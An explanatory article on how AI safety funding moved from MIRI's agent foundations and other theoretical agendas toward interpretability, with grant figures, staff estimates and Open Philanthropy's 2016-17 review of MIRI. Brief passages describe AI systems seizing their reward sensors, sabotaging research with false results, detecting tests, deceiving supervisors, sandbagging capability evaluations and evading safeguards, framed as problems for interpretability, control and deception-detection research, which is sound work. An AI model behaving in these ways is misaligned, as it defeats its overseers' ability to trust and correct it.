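# Why AI safety funders favored interpretability over agent foundations and other theoretical research

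## What are agent foundations and interpretability?

Agent foundations and interpretability are two areas of research on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agency, reasoning, goals and decision-making are, with the aim of helping to align very capable AI. Interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behavior by examining its internal workings. Agent foundations researchers mostly write definitions and proofs about idealized agents, while interpretability researchers mostly run experiments on existing language models and other neural networks.

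Agent foundations research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and most of it took place there until 2024. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

### Agent foundations

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the agenda that gave the field its name. MIRI adopted that title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from another it was pursuing in parallel, according to an update to the institute's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

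The agenda covers three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make the agent accept correction from its programmers (corrigibility). Most of the document is about the first problem, because Soares and Fallenstein thought it had the most questions that researchers could work on immediately. They called this part highly reliable agent design (HRAD) and divided it into four topics.

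Realistic world-models concern an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. For example, a computer might have to forecast the electricity use of the building it stands in. Its calculations draw power, so forecasting changes the answer, and it has no room for a complete model of a building that contains the computer itself. The standard idealization of learning leaves this difficulty out. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model, a predictor receives one bit at a time from its environment, considers every computer program that might be producing the bits, and favors short programs by giving one that is *k* bits long a starting weight of about 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The predictor sits outside the environment and has unlimited computing power. If the agent is inside the environment, it is unclear which worlds it should consider (each must contain the agent) and what makes one of them simpler than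 another. Goals raise a related difficulty. Theorists usually score an idealized agent by the rewards it observes, but an agent that was very good at raising this score would be likely to seize control of its own sensors. One could instead score it by how much diamond there is in the world, but then somebody has to locate the carbon atoms in a world-model that may use the terms of quantum physics and contain no atoms as such.

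Decision theory becomes hard when other agents can predict what you will do. Suppose two identical copies of a program play a game in which each can either take $1 or have $3 sent to the other. Whatever the other copy does, taking the dollar leaves a player $1 better off. A program that considers only what its action causes will therefore take it, and both copies end up with $1. Yet identical programs must choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are $1 each and $3 each. Soares and Fallenstein use such a case, a prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy, to argue that causal reasoning picks the wrong action when two choices are connected logically but not causally. Some philosophers defend taking the dollar. Those who disagree still have to say what counts as a copy. An opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time.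 This question matters in practice if real agents will deal with others who act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of them.

Logical uncertainty is the study of what a reasoner with limited time to calculate should believe. For example, if nobody has computed a particular digit of pi, a one in ten chance that it is a 7 seems right. Ordinary probability theory does not permit that answer, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the correct value must get probability 1 and the other nine 0. Almost all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty, since working out what a plan or a piece of software will do is also a calculation, and often one too long to finish. A reasoner with limited time has to consider possibilities that are in fact contradictory, such as the digit being 7 when it is really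 2, and reject them once it finds the contradiction. It also needs starting probabilities for mathematical statements. By 2014 Hutter and colleagues had defined a set with attractive properties, and Sawin and Demski had then shown that no program can approximate it. MIRI's later work on logical induction addressed this problem.

Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents more capable than oneself. An AI system that builds a successor has to decide whether to trust it. It cannot do so by working out everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. Similarly, someone who writes a chess program stronger than they are cannot predict its moves, though they may have good reason to expect it to win. In formal logic, the system also cannot justify trusting the successor on the grounds that both reason the same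 way and its own reasoning is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that trusts only proofs in such a system cannot establish that a successor using the same system is free of contradictions. Soares and Fallenstein granted that practical agents would not run on formal logic, but noted that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to use probabilities instead.

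Solving these problems would not produce a working AI system, and MIRI did not expect it to. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate their aim with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of all possible continuations and working backward. The tree is far too large to search, but programmers need the idea of it to understand what a practical chess program approximates and why its shortcuts work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess, before anyone built a system smarter than people.

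They did not think testing could replace such understanding, because a capable search process finds solutions that its designers never modeled. In their example, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Instead, it turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They conceded that practice has often come before theory and that their own early work might prove irrelevant. But they worried that people could build a very capable system out of heuristics nobody understood, and that such a system would probably be impossible to align.

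They chose these topics much as a grantmaker would, looking for concrete problems on which they could make progress immediately, that few others were studying, that would help alignment more than AI in general, and that people could not safely leave to AI systems. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalog of the field funded by Coefficient Giving, gives a more recent statement of the hope. It describes agent foundations researchers as wanting a rigorous account of agents and optimization that holds whatever the agents are made of. From this they would derive impossibility results and necessary conditions for alignment, and eventually designs that remain safe when a system examines and changes itself. The review's compilers spent only about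 two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in almost any of the topics, so it is better evidence of what each group hopes for than of whether the hope is sound.

### Other theoretical agendas

Several other programs work mainly by definition and proof, and together with agent foundations they make up the theoretical agendas.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove that a given AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) compares this to cryptography, where a proof narrows the question of whether a protocol is safe to whether the proof's assumptions hold. The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's predictor to choose its actions, and tries to fix its known defects. For instance, no computer can run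 AIXI, and it isn't guaranteed to learn to act well in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

Research on natural abstractions studies when different minds will arrive at the same concepts. According to *Natural Abstractions*, a review of this work, the main hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar concepts. The usual example is a gas in a box, where collisions between molecules soon wipe out all usable information except a few quantities such as the total energy, so any observer, human or not, ends up using those quantities to make predictions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned the idea into a theorem. When the gas is divided into well-separated chunks, its temperature has two properties: it can be worked out from any one chunk, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about another. The theorem concerns two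 agents who make the same predictions and whose hidden variables each account for everything the chunks have in common. If one agent's variable has both properties, it can always be worked out from the other agent's variable, and no other kind of variable comes with that guarantee.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on heuristic explanations. These are formal accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does, which researchers could use to predict when an unfamiliar input will lead to extreme behavior. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents one conjecture, that whatever researchers can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well by calculating from its structure. The practical interest is in rare failures, because a million random trials will almost certainly miss a disastrous behavior that occurs on one input in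 a billion.

The last agenda is that of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The team began with honesty and asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process would produce a system with some desired property in the limit, given enough good data, training time and network capacity. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this approach to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The paper proposes training the agent to be honest through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in the agent's outputs.

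### Interpretability

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which usually stay fixed afterward. The activations change with each input and together make up the network's internal activity. Language models have other components too, which also have fixed weights and changing activations. A researcher with access to the model can read any of these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and none is labeled.

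A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for a concept, such as "this text is in French". Researchers generally think a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so they look for features as directions, which are combinations of many activations. If *v* is the direction for French and *a* is the list of all activations at some point in the network, the dot product *v*·*a* measures how strongly the feature is present. The best-known tools for finding these directions are sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks.

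A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out part of a network's computation. In an image classifier, detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies might feed into a detector for cars. To test a proposed circuit, researchers might switch off the wheel detector, or replace its activation with one recorded from a different picture, and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations in this way.

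A probe is a simpler tool that researchers can build without understanding the model's computation. To build one for honesty, they record activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. Often the classifier is only a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so running it while the model is in use takes very little computation. A probe that works on new examples shows that the activations contain information related to honesty. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, which again takes an intervention to test.

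These tools are attractive for alignment because people would no longer have to judge an AI system by its outputs alone. A model that behaves well in a test may have recognized that it is being tested. Some researchers try to extract what a model knows but doesn't reveal. According to Arb Research's summary of their reasoning, reading this knowledge directly from the activations would let researchers supervise a model that was trying to deceive them, or one whose task was too difficult for people to check. Researchers who build lie detectors hope to use them to flag suspicious behavior after release and to catch models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Others compare a model before and after safety training to find out whether the training changed it deeply or only superficially.

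Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding this takes. Some pursue full reverse engineering, which means knowing a model's algorithm well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations and to alter its goals safely. Others, whose work Arb Research lists as pragmatic interpretability, set that aim aside. They apply lightweight tools such as probes to current problems such as hidden goals, and judge the tools by whether they help.

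### Overlap and alternatives

Some theoretical work studies trained networks, and some of that is hard to distinguish from interpretability. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly statement of strategy, John Wentworth treats better interpretability as the purpose of the theory. He plans to clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction for interpretability to work reliably, then find a good target among an AI system's internal concepts and point the system's search for plans at it. Part of the research would be to train networks of different designs on data from real physical systems and look for what they represent in common. Wentworth says this is "sort of" just interpretability.

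The other theoretical groups have ties to machine learning too. One current aim listed in Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* is a theory that may explain why deep learning generalizes as it does. UK AISI combines theory about where training settles with evidence from experiments, and names "formalisations of interpretability" among the methods it is keen to fund. MIRI itself had a machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed eight research areas on keeping learning systems aligned as they become more intelligent. Anyone comparing spending on theory with spending on interpretability has to decide where to count work like this.

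Funders can also support work outside both fields, and Arb Research lists dozens of other technical agendas. Researchers in AI control design procedures for getting useful work out of a model while assuming that it is trying to get around its safeguards. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning a model writes out before answering for signs of bad intent. Other groups remove dangerous material from the training data, or study what happens when many AI systems interact. Arb's list mostly leaves out policy work, technical standards and tests of general capabilities, which compete for some of the same money.

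## How did funding for the two change between 2013 and 2026?

Spending on agent foundations grew until 2020. MIRI then began to withdraw from it, while money for empirical work on AI safety, including interpretability, grew many times over. Theory therefore makes up a much smaller share of the field than it did in the mid-2010s. It is less clear whether theorists receive less money in absolute terms, because few funders break down spending by research agenda and British government bodies have recently put new money into some kinds of theory.

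### MIRI's growth and withdrawal

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it changed its name and made technical research its main activity. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in slightly less. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, said that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop putting extra time into fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and operations staff. MIRI would put any further money into prizes for solving open problems, and hoped to have $5 million for them.

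Open Philanthropy then made four main grants to MIRI, worth $14.6 million together.

| Year | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | None given, with a renewal likely the next year | – |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | $1.33 million |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $3.85 million |

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grew despite its doubts about the research. In 2016 it considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but those doubts led it to decide against this. In 2017 it was still skeptical but raised its support to about half of MIRI's annual budget. The next main grant came in February 2019, with a top-up that November. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes the pros and cons as much the same as before.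 Open Philanthropy repeated that assessment in 2020, when it made the largest grant MIRI had ever received.

By then MIRI depended heavily on this one funder. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the second half of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. At the same time, it announced much smaller grants of $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what MIRI had expected, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

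Only part of the money Open Philanthropy gave MIRI paid for agent foundations. The main grants from 2017 on were for general support, so they also covered MIRI's machine learning research, workshops, internships and administration. Open Philanthropy separately gave MIRI $150,000 for an AI safety retraining program. Some other money only passed through MIRI's accounts, including $100,000 from Open Philanthropy for AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI.

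MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, months after announcing its largest grant. It had come to think that the research was going too slowly to prevent a disaster, and in 2023 it turned to informing policymakers and the public. MIRI (2024) reported that its yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and was still $5.4 million in 2022. It projected $5.6 million for 2024, more than three times what it had spent in 2015. A growing part of this money paid for other work, so the totals are a poor measure of MIRI's spending on theory.

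MIRI cut back its research before its funding shrank, so a shortage of funds doesn't explain the withdrawal. It hadn't held a formal fundraiser since 2019, which it attributed partly to the major support it received in 2020 and 2021 and partly to its reduced research plans. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

### The growth of interpretability funding

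In October 2021, Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, offering each up to $1 million over up to two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions in the call. Bergal and Beckstead (2021), who ran the call, credited the description of that direction to Chris Olah, a prominent interpretability researcher. Most agent foundations research did not fit the call because it was about idealized agents.

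The awards followed in April 2022 and totaled $16.6 million, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). This single round was larger than Open Philanthropy's four main grants to MIRI combined. Six of the 24 named recipients were funded for interpretability, fewer than for either honesty in AI systems or better use of human feedback. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, didn't break down the total by research direction. If every recipient had received the same amount, interpretability's share would have been about $4 million.

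Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants for work other than evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. These figures come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a rough count from the funder's public database. Evaluations, which are empirical work like interpretability, took 68% of the $28 million in technical grants counted for 2024. The remaining $9 million or so went to interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training for new researchers and several other areas. The count took a few hours and sorted most grants by their names alone, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they are probably not wrong enough to change the finding that evaluations received most of the money in 2024.

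A shortage of grantmakers was one reason for the low totals. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder had been unable to hire enough people to assess such grants. Its staff had also looked for opportunities they were missing but found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

The next large call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (early 2025), offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Single grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, so one successful applicant could receive more than MIRI had received in 2016, 2017 or 2019. Of the call's 21 research areas, seven came under model transparency, which is mostly interpretability. Two areas allowed for theory about trained networks, while general conceptual work and entirely new approaches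 to aligning superintelligence had to meet a higher standard.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has since started a program for interpretability alone. It supports researchers at universities and nonprofits and concentrates on detecting deception by language models. The program includes a competition in which some teams prepare deceptive models and others must expose the deception without knowing in advance what it is (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Interpretability*). Awards are $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, with applications due in May 2026, according to *Request for Proposals* (2026), a notice from Tel Aviv University to its researchers. Schmidt Sciences calls the program a pilot, and its call for proposals describes interpretability as "uniquely promising" for reducing the risks of deception (*New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*).

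Grant totals leave out the interpretability researchers who work at AI companies. Arb Research lists interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but gives no budgets for them. It puts safety staff at less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five leading companies it compares, but at companies of this size that can still be more researchers than a nonprofit could pay. Company researchers can also work directly on models whose weights outsiders cannot see. Arb's catalog shows no comparable group of company teams working on agent foundations. Company spending therefore widens the gap between the two fields, though nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much.

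Total philanthropic funding has grown faster still in the past two years. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures cover much more than the *Brief analysis* did, so the two can't be combined into one series. According to a table in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy's funding was expected to rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million.

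These totals don't separate out interpretability funding, but they show that MIRI's grants were small by current standards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on robustness and publishes many interpretability papers, received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about twice what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in its four main grants.

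### How many people work in each field?

Funders rarely report spending by agenda, so staff estimates are the best available way to compare the two fields. Arb Research's 2025 catalog gives these estimates in full-time equivalents, which count two people working half time as one. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, used the same unit, and several entries appear in both.

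| Agenda | 2024 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (mainly sparse autoencoders) | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | No separate entry | 100–200 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Formal models of corrigibility and power-seeking | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |

Arb's estimates for reverse engineering and sparse coding add up to 150–300 people in 2025. Its estimates for eight theory agendas, most of them 1–10 people, add up to 14–73. The highest minimum among the eight is 5, for the asymptotic guarantees that interest the UK AI Security Institute. The top of the theory range is about half the bottom of the range for the two interpretability agendas, and Arb's interpretability section has twelve other entries. Agent foundations has its own entry in the theory section, but Arb gives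 no estimate for it.

The sums are rough because one person can appear under several agendas. Abram Demski, for example, is named under both agent foundations and tiling agents (research on whether an AI system that modifies itself will keep its goals), and Leo Gao under both reverse engineering and sparse coding. *Methodology*, which explains how the catalog was made, confirms that people and work can appear in more than one place. It describes in detail how the team collected and sorted papers but gives no method for estimating staff. The numbers are best read as informed guesses, though the compilers then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew.

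After publication, a commenter pointed out that the entry on AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, listed three papers under titles that didn't exist, although the links led to real work. The compilers had used language models to help process their sources. They also warn that they mostly capture easily recognized work, such as published papers. They could therefore undercount theorists, who may spend years on a problem before they have a result to publish.

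The total for theory also depends on what counts as theory. Arb estimates that 10–100 people work on guaranteed-safe AI, which it lists outside its theory section. Researchers in that area want AI systems to produce outputs, such as computer code or plans for controlling a machine, together with a guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification. Much of this work is mathematical, and counting it as theory would more than double the upper total. But it is very different from work on MIRI's questions about decision theory and logical uncertainty, and its growth would do little to help someone who wanted to study those questions.

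Iterative alignment, which adjusts a model's behavior by further training on its outputs, is a larger part of technical safety than interpretability. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it, and most of the industry funds it. The difference in funding between interpretability and theory is therefore part of a wider move toward experiments on existing models.

### Who pays for theory now?

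The 2024 review also recorded publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, which the 2025 edition doesn't compile. The 2024 review's figures allow a small comparison between theoretical and interpretability groups.

| Group or agenda | Field | Announced funding, 2023–24 | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, heuristic explanations | Theory | $1.7 million | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
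| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | $123,000 | EA Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA |
| Alex Altair's group, on formalizing agency | Theory | $60,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| QACI, a plan for giving an AI a fully formal goal | Theory | $55,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| EleutherAI's interpretability team | Interpretability | $2.6 million | Open Philanthropy and six others |
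| Atticus Geiger's group | Interpretability | $737,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Timaeus, on how structure forms during training | Interpretability | $700,050 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |

The four theoretical efforts received $1.94 million in total, most of which went to ARC. The other three received $238,000 combined, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy gave to Geiger's group. Open Philanthropy's grant funded two years of *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work*, which also included teaching materials and a mentorship program. The list is incomplete for both theoretical research and interpretability. The review lists EA Funds as the funder for natural abstractions but gives no amount, and it lists funding for mainstream interpretability only as in the millions, from roughly everyone.

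The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has supported an unusually wide range of theory, including work on agents with formally defined goals, Kosoy's learning theory and ARC's attempt to explain trained networks mathematically. It also gave $74,000 to Simplex, which uses a mathematical theory of prediction to interpret language models. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, makes smaller grants of the kind that allowed Altair's two-person group to start. Judging by these grants, neither fund requires theorists to work with deep learning systems.

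The Astera Institute, a private research foundation, supports Steven Byrnes, who studies how circuits in the brain produce human social instincts and whether designers could build something similar into AI. Arb estimates that one to five people work on this agenda. It is theoretical in that Byrnes runs few experiments on current models, but it relies more on neuroscience than on definitions and proofs.

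The British government has provided larger sums. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program on guaranteed-safe AI. The program accepts mathematical work that could help people specify what a system may do, model the world it acts in and check its outputs against the specification. ARIA also helps fund the learning-theoretic agenda. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from several partners. That fund is open to complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, but also to interpretability and other experimental work, so only part of it will reach theorists. Each program is larger than Open Philanthropy's total grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020.

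The 2026 calls still favor theory connected to existing systems. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) asks which theoretical predictions about how networks generalize hold up in practice. It also notes that research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors has so far been mostly theoretical, and it aims to encourage experiments. Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026) lists two award tiers under this agenda, one of up to $1 million and another of $1–5 million or more. ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others also ran a joint call on the risks of many AI agents interacting, with awards of up to $1 million and an August deadline. According to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* (2026), the call funds foundational research on how such groups of agents behave, which could include game theory.

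Coefficient Giving has continued to fund some theory. Arb names it as one of four funders of the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025, alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute. The three people working on that agenda are in a better position than most theorists. Arb names no funder for seven of the nine entries in its theory section, including agent foundations, though some of these researchers have funding that the compilers missed, as ARC's earlier grants suggest.

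Funding for agent foundations in the narrow sense has probably fallen in absolute terms since 2020. MIRI spent $7.7 million that year, and even if only a quarter of it paid for agent foundations, that would be about eight times the announced 2023–24 funding for Altair's group, Kosoy's agenda and QACI combined. MIRI paid for its own agenda from reserves until it closed the team in 2024. The successors would need a great deal of unreported money to make up the difference.

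Theoretical agendas may well receive more than they did in 2020, mainly because of the British programs. Their share of AI safety funding could still have fallen steeply, since Coefficient Giving's commitments alone roughly doubled in 2025 and were on course to almost triple in 2026. Theorists whose work connects to machine learning or formal verification have more places to apply than a decade ago, but those who want to continue MIRI's original program have lost the only large employer and now rely mostly on small grants.

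## How did the largest philanthropic funder judge agent foundations?

Open Philanthropy reviewed agent foundations in detail in 2016 and 2017, and it ranked research on agency against other AI safety topics when it invited proposals in 2025. Its staff and advisors doubted from the start that the research would help with AI systems built with deep learning, and they were unsure whether they could judge it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI some money in 2016 partly because of that uncertainty, but by 2025 the uncertainty had become a reason to hold research on agency to a higher standard than most other work.

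### The 2016 review

MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five were in highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the core of its agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisors, might have worked on.

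Christiano was one of four technical advisors, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four reviewed each of the written papers, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written a paper on one result, an early version of its approach to logical uncertainty, called logical induction. It wanted to keep the result confidential, so it presented it only to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. At the end, staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

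Olah and Amodei later championed interpretability at Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei co-founded in 2021, but that isn't evidence of why they judged MIRI's work as they did in 2016.

The advisors generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. They agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This scenario has since become much more likely. In 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years.

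Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. A draft by Vadim Kosoy (now Vanessa Kosoy) received very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisors' opinion by comparing the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

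This is a harsh comparison for a research institute, but it covers only the five results, which MIRI had picked partly to show the work of recent hires. Nate Soares later counted ten papers directly related to MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The comparison also addresses only technical output, not whether the student would have chosen questions that matter.

MIRI had warned that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they spent far more time talking with its staff than they had available. Soares estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers good on its own, and a 20% chance for another. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress. Suppose a reviewer had a 90% chance of being unimpressed if MIRI had made little progress, and an 80% chance if it had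 made a lot. Someone who thought substantial progress was 50% likely would then lower that estimate to 47% after an unfavorable review.

The warning is a problem because it protects MIRI from any review that outsiders could realistically carry out. Open Philanthropy noted it but saw no compelling alternative. One critic of MIRI thought that the research wasn't very good, and that this was a simpler explanation for why Dewey remained unpersuaded after 100 hours.

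Soares agreed that some of the mathematics was easy, and said that one proof had taken less than a week. But he thought the reviewers had missed the achievement, which was noticing a conflict between two ways of learning about unproved mathematical statements. A reasoner can follow logical connections, so that learning one theorem changes its confidence in statements that the theorem helps to prove or disprove. It can also follow statistical patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of pi. Scott Garrabrant, the main author of two of the papers, noticed that the most obvious algorithm for either kind of learning rules out the other. According to Soares, separating the two was one of the main insights that led to logical induction. A reviewer who asks how hard a theorem was to prove won't give any credit for this insight. Soares conceded that it is much harder to judge in retrospect how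 difficult an idea was to have than how difficult it was to formalize.

Soares also blamed himself for part of the result. He had sent several of the papers because MIRI considered them important, but they were poorly suited to outside review. In early conversations, Dewey had asked which accident would happen if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI didn't choose its problems by matching them to accidents. When Dewey wrote up his understanding halfway through, Soares found many misunderstandings. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and knew alignment research well, so a grantmaker without that background would presumably have understood the work less.

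Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the yearly amount it had considered. It thought its assessment might be wrong, because MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when almost nobody else did, and few people were clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because other funders were unlikely to pay for it.

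Open Philanthropy also had reasons to support MIRI that had little to do with the five papers. It expected MIRI to bring more technical people into AI safety, and it valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic and looked for ways standard approaches could fail. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI's staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and the funder wanted to compensate them for it. But the funder worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject. It wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

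### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his personal assessment of HRAD in 2017. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with various parts of a draft. He thought the assessment very likely contained mistakes, though he didn't know where, and published it anyway so that others could correct him.

Dewey first set out the best case for HRAD he could construct. The argument was that advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and that for many plausible systems there will be a point after which people can't intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to leave the system catastrophically misaligned. They should therefore understand what they are doing before they build the system, starting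 with how it should reason and make decisions. Dewey compared this to the case for basic science. Faraday, Einstein and Turing pursued questions that lacked satisfying answers, and found important things that nobody could have predicted. Staff at Open Philanthropy had spent over 100 hours trying to write more detailed arguments for HRAD, but found those less persuasive.

Soares called this a decent summary and made two corrections. He was worried about early design choices that look small but make the resulting system extremely hard to align, and did not expect every minor bug to be dangerous. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. Programs that run past the end have been a major source of security holes ever since. He also put less weight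 than Dewey on unforeseen problems. MIRI could already name several general ways for AI to go wrong, such as a system that learns to mislead its programmers because their false beliefs help it reach its goal. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many of these problems at once.

The failure Soares thought most likely was also less dramatic than the one in Dewey's summary. A careful team might never get its system to work, or might see that the system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. On this view, foundational research would help by giving such a team a starting point.

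Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. His doubt was whether HRAD would help, and he expressed it in rough probabilities:

| What Dewey was estimating | His credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD's results will be applicable to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| A mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | about 20% |
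| Another approach, learning to reason from humans, is more promising | about 75% |
| A mature HRAD would significantly help, given the other research that people will do | about 10% |

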